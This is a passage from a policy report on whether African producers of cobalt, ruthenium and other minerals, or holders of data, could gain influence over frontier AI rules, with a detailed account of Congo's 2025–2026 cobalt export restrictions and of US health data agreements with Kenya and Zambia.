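The real amount is probably far smaller. Most stationary batteries contain no cobalt, and many serve electricity grids. The minor industrial uses include everything the Cobalt Institute considered too small to list, and chips may be only one of them.

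Even if AI did use 9,600 tonnes of cobalt, that amount could come from outside Congo. Mines in other countries produced about 73,000 tonnes in 2025, more than seven times as much. Recyclers supplied about 28,000 tonnes, roughly a tenth of world demand. Data centre operators can also avoid cobalt by buying batteries made with iron and phosphorus, which already have a significant share of the Chinese market (Ewing, 2026, *Cobalt*).

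AI does raise demand for cobalt indirectly, through portable electronics. These used 15,000 tonnes more cobalt in 2025 than in 2024, and the Cobalt Institute attributes the rise partly to AI increasing the size of battery packs. But a shortage there would be a problem for phone makers and would not affect the training of frontier models.

### From a Congolese mine to an AI company

Three foreign companies mined more than 78% of Congo's cobalt in 2025, and more than 57% of the world's. They are China's CMOC, the Swiss miner and trader Glencore, and the Kazakh miner Eurasian Resources Group. CMOC alone produced 117,500 tonnes at Kisanfu and Tenke Fungurume, the two largest cobalt mines in the world. The hand-diggers in Hlophe's account produced less than 2% of Congo's cobalt at the end of 2024, when low prices had driven many of them out of the business. The Congolese government can still block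 cobalt exports, as it did in 2025.

After the border, cobalt has a long way to go before it reaches an AI company:

1. The mine ships cobalt hydroxide, an intermediate product that is usually 20% to 40% cobalt.
2. A refiner turns the hydroxide into battery chemicals or metal. China produced 79% of the world's refined cobalt in 2025.
3. Other factories, also mostly in China, make battery materials and then battery cells.
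4. An equipment maker builds the cells into a backup power system.
5. A cloud company installs the system in a data centre, where an AI developer may rent computers.

A cobalt shortage hurts refiners first, because their equipment and staff sit idle without cobalt hydroxide. It then affects makers of electric cars and portable electronics, because they use three-quarters of the world's cobalt. AI developers are affected last and may not notice the shortage at all.

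The companies in the first four steps have no say over AI models, but they could complain to a government that regulates AI. For most refiners, that is the Chinese government. But it could offer Congo a loan, a railway or a higher price for cobalt instead, and both sides would probably find any of these more natural than a change in Chinese AI policy.

Any leverage that African minerals provide in Washington depends more on defence than on AI. Ewing estimates that superalloys, mainly for aircraft engines, took 51% of the cobalt that American industry used in 2025. Congo is not a main supplier of that cobalt. Between 2021 and 2024, American importers bought 70% of their cobalt metal, oxides and salts from Norway, Finland, Canada and Japan, although some of those countries may refine African material. The US government also wants its allies and companies to own a larger share of Congolese mining.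 As part of that effort, the Orion Critical Minerals Consortium signed a non-binding memorandum to buy 40% of Glencore's two Congolese operations, which the deal valued at about $9 billion.

Congo therefore has minerals that both superpowers want, but neither wants them mainly for AI. Because its government faces a war in the eastern provinces, it is unlikely to give up money, infrastructure or help with security for a concession on AI rules.

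### Tantalum, copper and germanium

AI hardware has a more direct need for tantalum. Manufacturers use it in capacitors, small components that store electric charge and keep a circuit's voltage steady. Shivaprasad and Sinha, in *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears*, quote an analyst who expected AI data centres to buy large numbers of capacitors and memory chips containing tantalum in 2026. Some data centres also depend on tantalum for electricity, because the blades of the large gas turbines that power them can contain significant amounts.

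African mines produce most of the world's tantalum. Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, estimates that world production was 2,500 tonnes in 2025, of which Congo produced 1,300, Rwanda 400 and Nigeria 390, or about 84% together.

No government controls enough of the tantalum supply to bargain with it alone. Congo's Rubaya mine is in rebel-held territory, outside any official system for checking where minerals come from, and much of the country's tantalum ends up in China. When landslides hit Rubaya in early 2026, tantalum prices rose steeply. Argus' *Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply* (2026) attributes the rise to growing demand for capacitors and to disruption in both Congo and Rwanda. Interruptions do hurt buyers, but the government in Kinshasa could not have offered to end this one in return for a concession, because a landslide caused it. Rwanda, Congo's opponent in the eastern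 war, would also have to join any restriction.

Buyers could replace African tantalum if they had time. Most of the world's known tantalum resources are in Australia, Brazil, Canada and China, and Friedline considers them adequate for projected needs. American companies already get 64% of their imported ore from Australia. They get 47% of their imported metal and powder from China, much more than from any African country. Capacitor makers can also switch to aluminium, ceramics or niobium, although they may pay more or get a worse component.

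Copper is in almost everything in a data centre, from the wiring inside chips to the cables and transformers that supply power. But Africa's position in copper is much weaker. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) estimates that Congo and Zambia together mined 4.1 million of the world's 23 million tonnes in 2025, less than Chile alone. China refined nearly half the world total. The United States bought 97% of its imported refined copper from Chile, Canada, Peru and Mexico.

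If Congo and Zambia stopped exporting copper, the world price would jump and data centres would cost more to build. But every builder, carmaker and power company would pay the higher price too, including those in other African countries. Congo and Zambia would give up one of their main sources of income to put pressure on a few companies that could easily afford the remaining copper. Power companies could also use aluminium for some of their cables.

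Manufacturers add germanium to the glass in optical fibre, which carries data within and between data centres. Congo has substantial germanium-rich deposits, including mine waste that companies can reprocess. But *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists no African country among those known to refine the metal commercially, and names China as the leading producer. Congo can't threaten to cut off a metal that buyers mostly get elsewhere. It could still offer to supply countries that want to depend less on China, and might ask for concessions on AI in return.

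### Why small amounts can matter

The tonnage of a metal is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose a hard disk sells for $400 and contains $1 worth of a metal that nothing can replace. A manufacturer that runs out of the metal loses the whole $400 sale. This is the best argument for taking mineral leverage seriously even where AI uses a tiny share of world supply.

The same figures show why such a manufacturer is hard to hurt. If the price of the metal rises tenfold, the disk costs $9 more to make, or about 2% of its selling price. A chemical plant that spends a large part of its budget on the metal may have to use less of it, and the disk maker can buy what the plant gives up. The disk maker can also stockpile the metal. If it sells 10 million disks a year, two years' supply costs $20 million at the old price and takes up very little space.

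Hardware makers can outbid other buyers only while someone has metal to sell. To stop hardware production, a government would have to cut off nearly all the supply, prevent resale through other countries, and hold out longer than the stocks last.

China came closer to meeting these conditions than any African country could. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. According to Tolcin's figures, American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, from 21,000 kilograms to 7,000. But imports of germanium dioxide, a compound that fibre makers can use, rose from 11,000 kilograms to 17,000, probably because buyers wanted to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods. Combined imports of the two fell by only a quarter.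 The average price of the metal roughly doubled, but American companies kept building data centres.

The case is an imperfect guide because one year is a short time and buyers may have been using up stocks. New gallium projects have since entered early development in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, which should make a second ban less effective than the first.

### Platinum and ruthenium

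Adams counts platinum-group metals among South Africa's sources of leverage and puts the country's share of world reserves at about 88%. The Geological Survey's *Platinum-Group Metals* (Schulte, 2026) lists 63 million kilograms in South Africa out of just over 76 million worldwide, a slightly lower share of about 83%.

Neither percentage helps much in predicting a shortage next year, because reserves are still in the ground. South Africa mined about 71% of the world's platinum in 2025 but only 37% of its palladium, less than Russia mined. The platinum-group metals are six elements with different uses, so the leverage depends on which one an AI company needs.

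#### Platinum

The World Platinum Investment Council, which leading producers founded to encourage investment in the metal, lists several uses connected with AI. Disk makers put platinum in the magnetic coating that stores data. Chipmakers deposit it in films a few atoms thick. Glass makers draw molten glass through platinum-rhodium nozzles to produce the fibres in circuit boards, and other manufacturers grow crystals for optical connections in platinum crucibles. The council has an incentive to emphasise demand from AI, but it says it is too soon to quantify how much AI could add.

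Its figures for whole industries suggest that AI hardware uses little platinum. It expects all electrical uses, including disks and chips, to take 119,000 ounces in 2026, or about 3.7 tonnes. According to Schulte, recyclers in the United States recovered 8.6 tonnes from scrapped catalytic converters in 2025, enough to meet that worldwide demand more than twice over. The glass industry is expected to need another 11.7 tonnes in 2026, which would bring the total to about 9% of what the world mines. If South Africa restricted exports, carmakers and jewellers would be affected long before AI companies were.

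#### Ruthenium

The case that AI hardware depends on an African mineral is strongest for ruthenium. Mines worldwide produced only about 30 tonnes of it in 2025, more than 90% of it in South Africa. Johnson Matthey (2026), a British company that processes platinum-group metals, calls platinum and ruthenium "critical" for the magnetic layers of hard disks. IPA says that manufacturers use ruthenium paste in the resistors of almost every chip device, and that ruthenium wiring should become more important as chips get smaller.

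Other mines could not easily make up for a loss of South African supply. Miners produce ruthenium only as a by-product of platinum, palladium or nickel, so a higher ruthenium price does not by itself lead them to mine more. Deposits in Russia, Zimbabwe and North America contain much less ruthenium, and a large new underground mine takes six to eight years to build. Cloud companies cannot easily recover the metal from old disks either, because each disk contains too little to be worth the effort.

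Ruthenium is already in short supply. Reuters' *Ruthenium prices hit record high as AI boom squeezes supply* (2026) cites a forecast that demand will exceed supply by 203,000 ounces in 2026, about a fifth of annual mine production. By March the price had reached $1,750 an ounce, triple the price a year earlier. Johnson Matthey still expects hard disk makers to use more ruthenium in 2026 than in any of the previous four years, and the chemical industry to use less. This is consistent with disk makers outbidding chemical companies.

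The price of ruthenium alone would not hurt AI companies. At $1,750 an ounce, all the ruthenium mined in a year costs about $1.7 billion, less than 0.3% of $600 billion, ORF's lower figure for the largest cloud companies' spending in 2026. But a complete South African export ban would leave the world's buyers less than 3 tonnes of newly mined ruthenium a year, and after stocks ran out, some buyers would get none at any price.

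Ruthenium also has a shorter supply chain to frontier AI developers than cobalt does. South African companies refine most of their own metal, whereas cobalt goes through Chinese refiners. Disk makers sell directly to cloud companies such as Google, which also develops frontier AI. Google could at least grant a request for incident reports or language tests, which a Chinese cobalt refiner could not do.

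South Africa could probably also afford to withhold its ruthenium. At the average price for 2025, the ruthenium was worth around $600 million, and refiners could store it while platinum and palladium exports continued. Since the metal keeps its value, the publicly listed companies that own the mines would mostly be postponing sales. They would still object, and they have influence. The government would need legal powers to make them hold back a product at record prices.

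The main weakness is that disk makers are already learning to use less ruthenium. In July 2025 an analyst quoted in *Ultra-rare metal rides AI boom as commodities star performer* said storage technology based on other elements was still very expensive. By early 2026, according to IPA, manufacturers were producing disks that use heat-assisted magnetic recording, which heats the surface to fit in more data and needs much less ruthenium. These disks use more platinum, which also comes mostly from South Africa but is far easier to find elsewhere. Cloud companies can also pay more to store data on solid-state drives, which contain no magnetic disk.

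A ruthenium ban would also hurt AI developers less than it would hurt disk makers. Disks already in use would keep working, so developers could keep training and selling models, but cloud companies would have to add storage more slowly or at higher cost. To avoid that, a developer might agree to some safety tests, but it would be unlikely to accept binding limits on its research. South Africa also has only a few years to use the threat of a ban, because each new generation of disks weakens it.

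## What happened when Congo restricted cobalt exports

AI hardware needs cobalt much less than it needs ruthenium, but an African government has actually withheld cobalt. The Democratic Republic of Congo stopped all cobalt exports in February 2025, replaced the ban with quotas that October, and banned exports again on November 30, 2026. These restrictions give negotiators real figures on how much withholding a mineral hurts buyers, how long the effect lasts, and what other governments will offer in return.

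### Five decisions in 21 months

Cobalt prices had been falling since 2022. By mid-February 2025, buyers in China were paying as little as $5.60 a pound for cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export. The Cobalt Institute puts that price at or below the cost of production. Congo taxes cobalt exports by their market value, so the government was losing revenue too. ARECOMS, Congo's regulator for strategic minerals, announced an export ban and then made four more decisions.

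| Date | Decision | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2025 | Ban on all cobalt exports for four months | Reduce the surplus on the world market |
| June 21, 2025 | Three-month extension | Run down stocks that were still high |
| October 16, 2025 | Quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025, then 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027 | Keep the market stable and encourage processing in Congo |
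| End of June 2026 | Companies lose any quota they did not use in the first half of the year | Put more of the exports under state control |
| November 30, 2026 | Second ban, with a review after four months | Reduce oversupply and revise the quota system |

The annual quota was less than half of what Congo produced in 2024, according to New America's *The DR Congo's Cobalt Power Move*. It included a "strategic quota" of 9,600 tonnes that ARECOMS could give to exporters of its choice. ARECOMS divided most of the rest according to each company's average production over the previous three years. This method hurt China's CMOC because its huge Kisanfu mine opened only in 2023. CMOC opposed the quotas, while Glencore, whose mines are older, broadly accepted them.

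No cobalt left Congo under the new quotas in 2025 because the procedures requiring exporters to pay a 10% royalty in advance and submit samples for testing were not ready in time, the Cobalt Institute reports. ARECOMS let companies carry their 2025 quotas into 2026, but in June it took back the unused portion and added it to the strategic quota. Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) describes this as tightening control over shipments. A trader told Yu and Wang (2026) of S&P Global that the withdrawal could affect 20,000 to 22,000 tonnes.

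When ARECOMS announced the second ban, it blamed slowing consumption, growing stocks and speculation for the fall in prices, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The ban also covers cargoes that ARECOMS had authorised but companies had not shipped by November 29. Exports will not restart after four months unless ARECOMS makes a new decision. None of the aims ARECOMS stated in 2025 or 2026 concerned AI.

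### Prices and export earnings

Cobalt hydroxide cost $5.90 a pound at the start of 2025 and $11.50 by March, because buyers rushed to secure supplies after the ban. The price then barely moved for three months while Chinese refiners drew on their stocks. As those stocks ran low, it climbed to $15.25 by the end of September. It reached $25.30 in the last quarter, after quotas replaced the ban. By then buyers knew the restrictions could last until the end of 2027, and paperwork was still delaying exports.

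The cobalt price peaked in April 2026 at more than four times its starting level, then fell by almost half by late November, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). Congo exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, about 42% of the more than 145,000 tonnes it exported in the same months of 2024. Multiplying price by volume gives a rough index of what the exports were worth.

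| | Price | Volume | Export value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restrictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the April 2026 price | 4 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| At the November 2026 price | 2 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

At this volume, Congo's exports are worth more than before only while cobalt sells for more than roughly $14 a pound, about 2.4 times its starting price. The index is crude because it applies a single price to nine months of exports and starts when cobalt was unusually cheap.

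It also leaves out the cost of the first ban. Congo exported only about 41,000 tonnes in 2025, all before the ban, or around a fifth of a normal year's exports. If a normal year's exports at the old price are worth 1, exports in 2025 were therefore worth about 0.2. Even if the April 2026 price had held for all of 2026, the two years together would come to 1.9, slightly less than the 2.0 from two normal years at the old price.

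Congo's government can reply that the old price would probably have fallen further, because mines were still producing more cobalt than the world used. Much of the unsold cobalt is also still in Congo. The Cobalt Institute's figures imply that Congo mined about 197,000 tonnes in 2025, so roughly 156,000 tonnes did not leave the country. But buyers know about that stockpile and have a reason to wait in case it is released.

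Congolese authorities projected treasury revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2026, compared with $617 million without any intervention, according to the opinion article *DRC is setting the terms of global competition for critical minerals*. The article put the cobalt price at just over $56,000 a tonne. At that price, the 61,441 tonnes exported by September would have sold for about $3.4 billion, and the state collects only part of the sale price. By late November the price was around $33,500 a tonne.

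Congo could bear the cost of a ban better than many exporters. Its mines produce cobalt as a by-product of copper, typically one tonne for every ten of copper, so they could keep running and selling copper while the cobalt piled up. People who dig cobalt by hand had less protection. The state company with the exclusive right to buy their cobalt can export only 470 tonnes a month.

### How buyers adjusted

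Stockpiles protected buyers at first. Chinese state bodies had bought large amounts of cheap cobalt in 2024, and refiners had enough stored to last the first months of the ban. By the autumn of 2025, some companies had only a few weeks' supply left.

Indonesia became the main alternative. Its nickel producers recover cobalt as a by-product, and in 2025 they raised their cobalt output by 29% to 42,500 tonnes, slightly more than Congo exported that year. The ban did not cause most of this growth, because several of the plants had opened in 2024, but high prices made them more profitable. The Cobalt Institute expects Indonesia to add more production than Congo by 2030. However, Indonesian plants need large amounts of sulphur, and the conflict between the United States and Iran has threatened their supplies from the Middle East.

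Recyclers also supplied more. A producer told Yu and Wang that about 3,000 tonnes of recycled cobalt a month was available by mid-2026. Over a year that would be 36,000 tonnes, more than a third of Congo's annual quota. Some of the recycled cobalt came from imported battery scrap, which China had begun allowing again in August 2025, six months into Congo's export ban.

CMOC warned that Congo's limits could speed up the move to cobalt-free batteries. In the first five months of 2026, batteries made with iron and phosphorus were 81.8% of Chinese battery production, while the share containing nickel, manganese and cobalt fell from 20.1% to 18.2%. It is hard to say how much Congo's limits contributed, because the shift began years earlier. In 2025, however, cobalt-containing batteries gained two percentage points of worldwide battery production for electric vehicles.

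By the middle of 2026, weak demand mattered more than Congolese policy. "Supply is no longer the dominant factor," one trader told Yu and Wang. Chinese phone shipments had fallen, which some traders linked to expensive chips, and many buyers were waiting for cobalt to get cheaper. When ARECOMS took back the unused quotas, the market hardly reacted.

The second ban can also keep much less cobalt off the market than the first. Congo was exporting about 16,000 tonnes a month in 2024, so the first ban, which lasted nearly eight months, withheld roughly 125,000 tonnes. The ordinary quotas for 2026 allow 7,250 tonnes a month, so a four-month ban would withhold about 29,000 tonnes.

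### What Congo got from other governments

#### The United States

Congo's largest diplomatic gain in this period was a partnership with the United States, but the cobalt ban was probably not the main reason for it. RANE's *Trump Goes Hunting for Congo's Minerals* (2026) reports that in early 2025, when rebels backed by Rwanda were advancing in the east, Congo offered the United States preferential access to its minerals in return for help with security. The US government mediated a peace deal between Congo and Rwanda that June, and the United States and Congo signed their partnership on December 4.

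Under its *Strategic Partnership Agreement* with the United States, Congo lists mining assets and unexplored areas in a reserve and gives American investors the right to make the first offer for them. It also promises to change its tax law within a year. The United States "intends" to provide technical assistance and mobilise finance, but the agreement commits neither government to spending money.

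Public Citizen's *Critical Minerals and Contested Sovereignty* (2026), a memo by four American campaign and church groups, criticises this imbalance between Congolese duties and American intentions. Its criticism of the wording is fair, but it wrongly states that Americans must hold a majority of every project. The agreement also accepts projects in which investors from the United States or other approved countries own 40% and have effective control.

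A US government lender has since said it could provide up to $1 billion for a Congolese railway, and Newsday reported a health partnership in which the United States would contribute up to $900 million over five years. It is hard to tell how much of this money Congo would have received without its minerals. Congo has gained less on security, which Kinshasa wanted most, as fighting in the east continued after the peace deal.

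Under the agreement, Congo keeps the right to decide its own export policy, including whether to restrict cobalt. But ARECOMS must notify the United States of any change to quotas or bans so that the two governments can discuss it.

An unsigned copy of the agreement has no provision on AI. The closest is a plan to explore scientific and technological cooperation, including exchanges and training. A committee with five officials from each country oversees the partnership and can take on new functions if both governments agree in writing. Congolese officials could therefore use the cooperation plan to ask for American help testing AI models in Lingala or Swahili without renegotiating the agreement.

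Congo would have little to offer in exchange for influence over the rules for frontier AI, because it has already granted American investors the access they wanted. It can withdraw from the agreement only after five years' notice, which is too long for a threat to withdraw to be effective.

#### The EU and China

There is less evidence that Congo gained anything from the European Union. The EU's minerals partnership with Congo dates from 2023, so the export ban cannot have led to it. New America also reports that the EU gave "strategic project" status to a planned cobalt refinery in Zambia, Congo's neighbour.

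The restrictions affected China most directly. Its imports of partly processed cobalt from Congo fell from almost 200,000 tonnes in the first four months of 2025 to 5,000 in the same months of 2026, as Home (2026) reports in *Congo pivots westward under cover of cobalt controls*. These tonnages are for the whole product, not just the cobalt in it. There is no sign that Beijing offered Congo a policy concession to restore the supply.

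Chinese companies have responded by holding back investment. In *Realignment without reward*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, executives said they planned no major new projects in Congo. They blamed political uncertainty, tighter export rules and Kinshasa's apparent turn towards the United States. Congo may therefore end up with fewer new mines and refineries because of its restrictions.

### Pax Silica and other minerals groups

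Congo might have more influence over AI if it took part in the groups where large buyers plan their supply chains. The most relevant is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that covers minerals and AI technology. A partial list of its launch participants by Namma KPSC (2025), an Indian exam-preparation site, includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, but no African country. The list may not match current membership, because the United States announced an expansion in June 2026, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the EU joined at the same time.

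Membership in Pax Silica would not necessarily give an African mineral producer a say over AI safety. At its launch, the initiative focused on joint investment, protecting sensitive technology and building trusted supply networks. A government admitted for its minerals would find it easier to ask for a refinery than for a role in testing models.

The G7 has its own minerals plans, and in June 2026 it was considering a target of cutting dependence on any single rare earth supplier to below 60% by 2030. News Times' *African Mineral Producers Face Litmus Test Under G7 Supply Chain Plan* (2026) reports that the plan could bring African producers more Western investment, but that their role in shaping future supply chains remains a concern. Producers' main ambition is to process more of their minerals at home. Thomas Scurfield, an economist at the Natural Resource Governance Institute, says in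 Dialogue Earth's *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean* that a multilateral trading bloc "doesn't seem to move the needle" on this.

The committee set up under the US partnership is probably Congo's best channel for now. It decides by consensus, so Congo can block a proposal but cannot make the United States accept one.

### Zimbabwe's lithium and China's rare earths

Zimbabwe banned exports of unprocessed lithium ore in December 2022. The ban attracted more than $1 billion of Chinese investment in local processing, according to New America, but it had little effect on the world market because China could buy lithium from Australia and Chile. Zimbabwe succeeded because mining companies that wanted to keep exporting could meet its demand by building processing plants.

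Congo is now trying something similar with a June 2026 ban on exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, meant to force companies to process more in the country, according to Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). The order probably matters more for copper, since most Congolese cobalt already leaves as hydroxide, a more processed product.

China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, had a much larger political effect. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers, including Ford, had to pause production. China announced wider controls in October, and at the end of that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls, and the United States cut a tariff on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. The United States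 also suspended for a year a rule that extended its technology export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

China had therefore used minerals to change an American technology rule, which is close to what some Africans hope to do with AI. Differences between the three cases help explain their results.

| | Congo's cobalt | Zimbabwe's lithium | China's rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who felt it first | Mostly Chinese refiners | Companies exporting raw ore | Manufacturers in many countries |
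| Other supplies | Stocks, Indonesia, recycling | Australia and Chile | Very little in the short term |
| Could the government choose which buyers to supply? | Not through ordinary quotas | Not through a general ban | Yes, through licences |
| Main gain | A higher price for a time | Investment in processing | Lower US tariffs and a suspended technology rule |

China's greatest advantage was that it refined the metals and made the magnets. Its controls directly affected foreign factories, whose owners could complain to governments that could make concessions. Congo's cobalt goes mainly to Chinese refiners, so American companies and officials had much less reason to press for a deal.

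Chinese officials could also refuse a licence to one buyer and grant it to another. Congo's ordinary quotas limit how much each mining company may export, whoever buys the cobalt, so Congo cannot use them to reward a country that makes a concession. But ARECOMS could in principle reserve the strategic quota for exporters who sell to a chosen country. If it added 20,000 to 22,000 tonnes of unused quotas to the original 9,600, it would have about 30,000 tonnes to allocate, more than a tenth of what the world uses in a year.

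China could also withstand a long dispute with the United States, which depended on it for many other goods, while Congo was asking the United States for help with a war. The truce between Washington and Beijing came two weeks after Congo's quotas took effect. New America concludes from this timing that the two governments will put deals with each other first, and argues that African producers would do better to coordinate their export policies.

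### Whether the restrictions worked

Kinshasa can make a good case that its policy succeeded. The policy turned a surplus into a shortage outside Congo without help from rising demand, and in late November cobalt hydroxide still sold for about twice its price before the first ban. In April, Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026) reported that the presidency expected tax revenue to rise substantially. A diplomat quoted in allAfrica's *La RDC suspend ses exportations de cobalt* (2026) thought the first ban had worked rather well.

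Sceptics can point out that ARECOMS needed a second ban only 13 months after lifting the first. The cobalt price took about 14 months to peak, then fell by almost half in roughly seven, even though the quotas remained in force. Meanwhile, Indonesia and the recyclers gained customers, some of whom may not return to Congolese cobalt.

The restrictions worked as ARECOMS intended for about a year, which is long enough to help a government that needs money but a short time to win a rule on AI. A target that expects the price to fall can agree to talks, ask for technical studies and wait until the threat weakens. The best time for Congo to present any political demand was between October 2025 and April 2026, when stocks were low and the price was highest. Congo signed its agreement with the United States during those months, but the agreement included no term on AI.

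### Why a higher cobalt price does not influence AI rules

Even at its peak, the price of cobalt put almost no pressure on AI developers. If data centre batteries and chips use 9,600 tonnes a year, the upper bound calculated earlier, a rise from $21,000 to $56,000 a tonne would add $336 million to the industry's annual bill. That is about 0.06% of $600 billion, the lower estimate of what the largest cloud companies will spend in 2026.

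A developer's share of that sum could still be more than the cost of sending Congo incident reports. But Congo can't lower the world price for a developer without lowering it for every carmaker and phone maker too. If Congo exports its full quota, each $1,000 off the price of a tonne costs its exporters about $97 million a year and saves AI companies less than $10 million, so Congo would do better not to lower the price.

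Selling cobalt to a particular government is more promising. Gécamines, Congo's state mining company, wants the right to sell up to 40,000 tonnes a year through a joint venture. The US government plans to support the venture, partly to improve American access to cobalt. Congo could offer the United States a guaranteed share of that cobalt in return for a small commitment on AI, such as safety tests in Congolese languages. The US government could arrange the tests through its own institute or ask American developers to run them. But Congolese officials would have to want the tests more than the military help they could ask for instead.

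## Using data, data labour and skilled people

Congo could stop cobalt exports because each tonne has to cross a border. Governments find it harder to hold back the data and people that AI developers use. A company can copy a dataset in minutes, a contractor can move its work to another country, and a researcher can take a job abroad. Ministries do hold many records themselves, but private firms employ most data workers, and researchers choose their own employers.

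### What a state can withhold after publication

Developers train language models partly on text copied from public websites, but this text gives African governments almost no leverage. Once a developer has copied a Nigerian newspaper's archive, Nigeria's government cannot get it back. The publisher can put new articles behind a paywall, but that is the publisher's decision, and the old copies remain in use.

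Speech and text in African languages are relatively scarce online, so someone usually has to pay speakers to record or write them. Whoever holds the resulting collection can refuse access until it is published. Mozilla's Common Voice project has released a large collection of Kinyarwanda speech into the public domain, so any company can use the recordings without permission from Rwanda or the speakers.

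Even unpublished recordings are worth no more to a developer than the cost of making new ones, unless it needs them quickly. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or roughly $240 an hour. At that rate, a developer could record 2,000 hours of Hausa for about $490,000, so without a tight deadline it would refuse any concession worth more than that.

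Test questions are a partial exception. Once a test is public, developers can train on it, so a good score no longer shows much. If an African institute writes safety tests in Hausa and keeps them secret, it can use them on one model after another. A developer could write its own tests, but customers and regulators would have more reason to trust the institute's.

Governments have the most control over health, tax and identity records, because ministries collect and store them. A ministry cannot take back a copy it has handed over, but it can withhold next year's records. It can also let a developer run software on government computers and take away only the results. Patients have rights over their records too, so a ministry that trades those records for influence may be sued.

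### Licences that reserve benefits for African communities

Two African licences are designed to keep some of the value of language data for the people who produce it. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria, gives open terms to users in developing countries, while users in richer countries are expected to return a benefit to the community, in money or another form. The Esethu licence, introduced in 2025 with a collection of isiXhosa speech, favours African users and puts licence income into producing more data.

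A licensor could ask for a safety benefit instead. It might let a developer use its Hausa recordings on condition that the developer publishes safety results for its models in Hausa.

There is little evidence that anyone has enforced either licence against a large developer. The community would first have to discover that the developer used its recordings, which is hard because companies rarely publish full lists of their training data. It might then have to sue in the United States, where the developer could argue that training is "fair use" under copyright law. In June 2025 an American judge accepted that argument for books Anthropic had bought, but not for its library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. African licensors would be better protected if they made each developer sign a contract before downloading the data, because they could then sue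 for breach of contract as well.

### Indonesia's influenza samples

Indonesia changed an international rule by withholding biological material and data. It stopped sending influenza samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) in December 2006, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). Indonesia was then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, which scientists feared would cause the next pandemic. It objected that the WHO's system did not ensure fair access to vaccines made from its samples. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework that linked the sharing of such viruses to wider access to vaccines and other products.

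Indonesia had several advantages that holders of language data lack. Vaccine makers needed samples of the strains circulating there, and new ones as the virus changed. Indonesia also made its demand to the organisation that ran the sharing system, and the demand was about the samples themselves. Even so, getting the framework took more than four years, and withholding samples during an outbreak could have endangered Indonesians as well as everyone else.

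### Health data in American aid agreements

African governments faced a similar choice in 2025 and 2026, but this time a donor could punish them for refusing. After dismantling its aid agency, USAID, the United States offered new health agreements to individual governments. By July 1, 2026, 34 countries had signed, 25 of them African, according to the Center for Policy Impact's *Extractive Bilateralism*.

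Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examined seven of the African agreements. Six require the governments to negotiate broad data-sharing arrangements, and all seven let American officials see data during audits. Separate agreements cover specimens from disease outbreaks. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) reports that these require a government to send specimens and related data within five days of a request. The standard terms let the United States pass this material to up to ten American organisations outside government. The supplying country is not guaranteed any resulting treatment and would have to pay for it.

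#### Kenya

Kenya signed its health aid agreement with the United States on December 4, 2025. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), a report by Chinese state media, says the United States pledged about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya roughly $850 million. Human Rights Watch found that the agreement applies Kenyan law to information shared in audits and requires the data protection commissioner's consent to share it, but doesn't extend these protections to the wider data sharing.

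Kenya's High Court suspended the agreement on December 19. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October (allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026)). The judges thought patients might die if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria stopped, and that this outweighed the risks of going ahead. They did not decide whether the agreement violates Kenyans' right to privacy. That case was still in court in late November, when the American envoy, Carla Benini, said patient data would be anonymised (The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026)).

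Kenya did not negotiate a specimen-sharing agreement and chose to test outbreak specimens jointly with the United States, according to a health ministry official cited by Public Citizen. Tanzania's health minister said that Tanzania had not entered into a specimen agreement either, yet both countries got a health agreement.

#### Zambia

Zambia held out for about ten months, although it depended heavily on American money. PEPFAR, the US HIV programme, paid for 84% of Zambia's HIV response in 2024, and 1.3 million Zambians take HIV medicine (Cullinan, 2026, *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*).

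The United States wanted minerals as well as data. Human Rights Watch describes a leaked draft that made the health agreement conditional on a separate pact, which reportedly required reforms to Zambia's mining sector. Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, denied that any draft had mentioned minerals. But the foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, said Zambia had insisted on separating the two agreements.

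The United States and Zambia signed the health financing pact on October 8, 2026, after removing the clauses on patient data and specimens. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States is to contribute $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million. American money will still help build health data systems that can exchange programme data on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and outbreaks, so some information may continue to be shared. The minerals talks are continuing.

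Zambia got better terms than its neighbours (Motsoeneng, 2026, *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*). It is Africa's second-largest copper producer, which probably gave the United States a reason to keep negotiating.

#### Zimbabwe and Ghana

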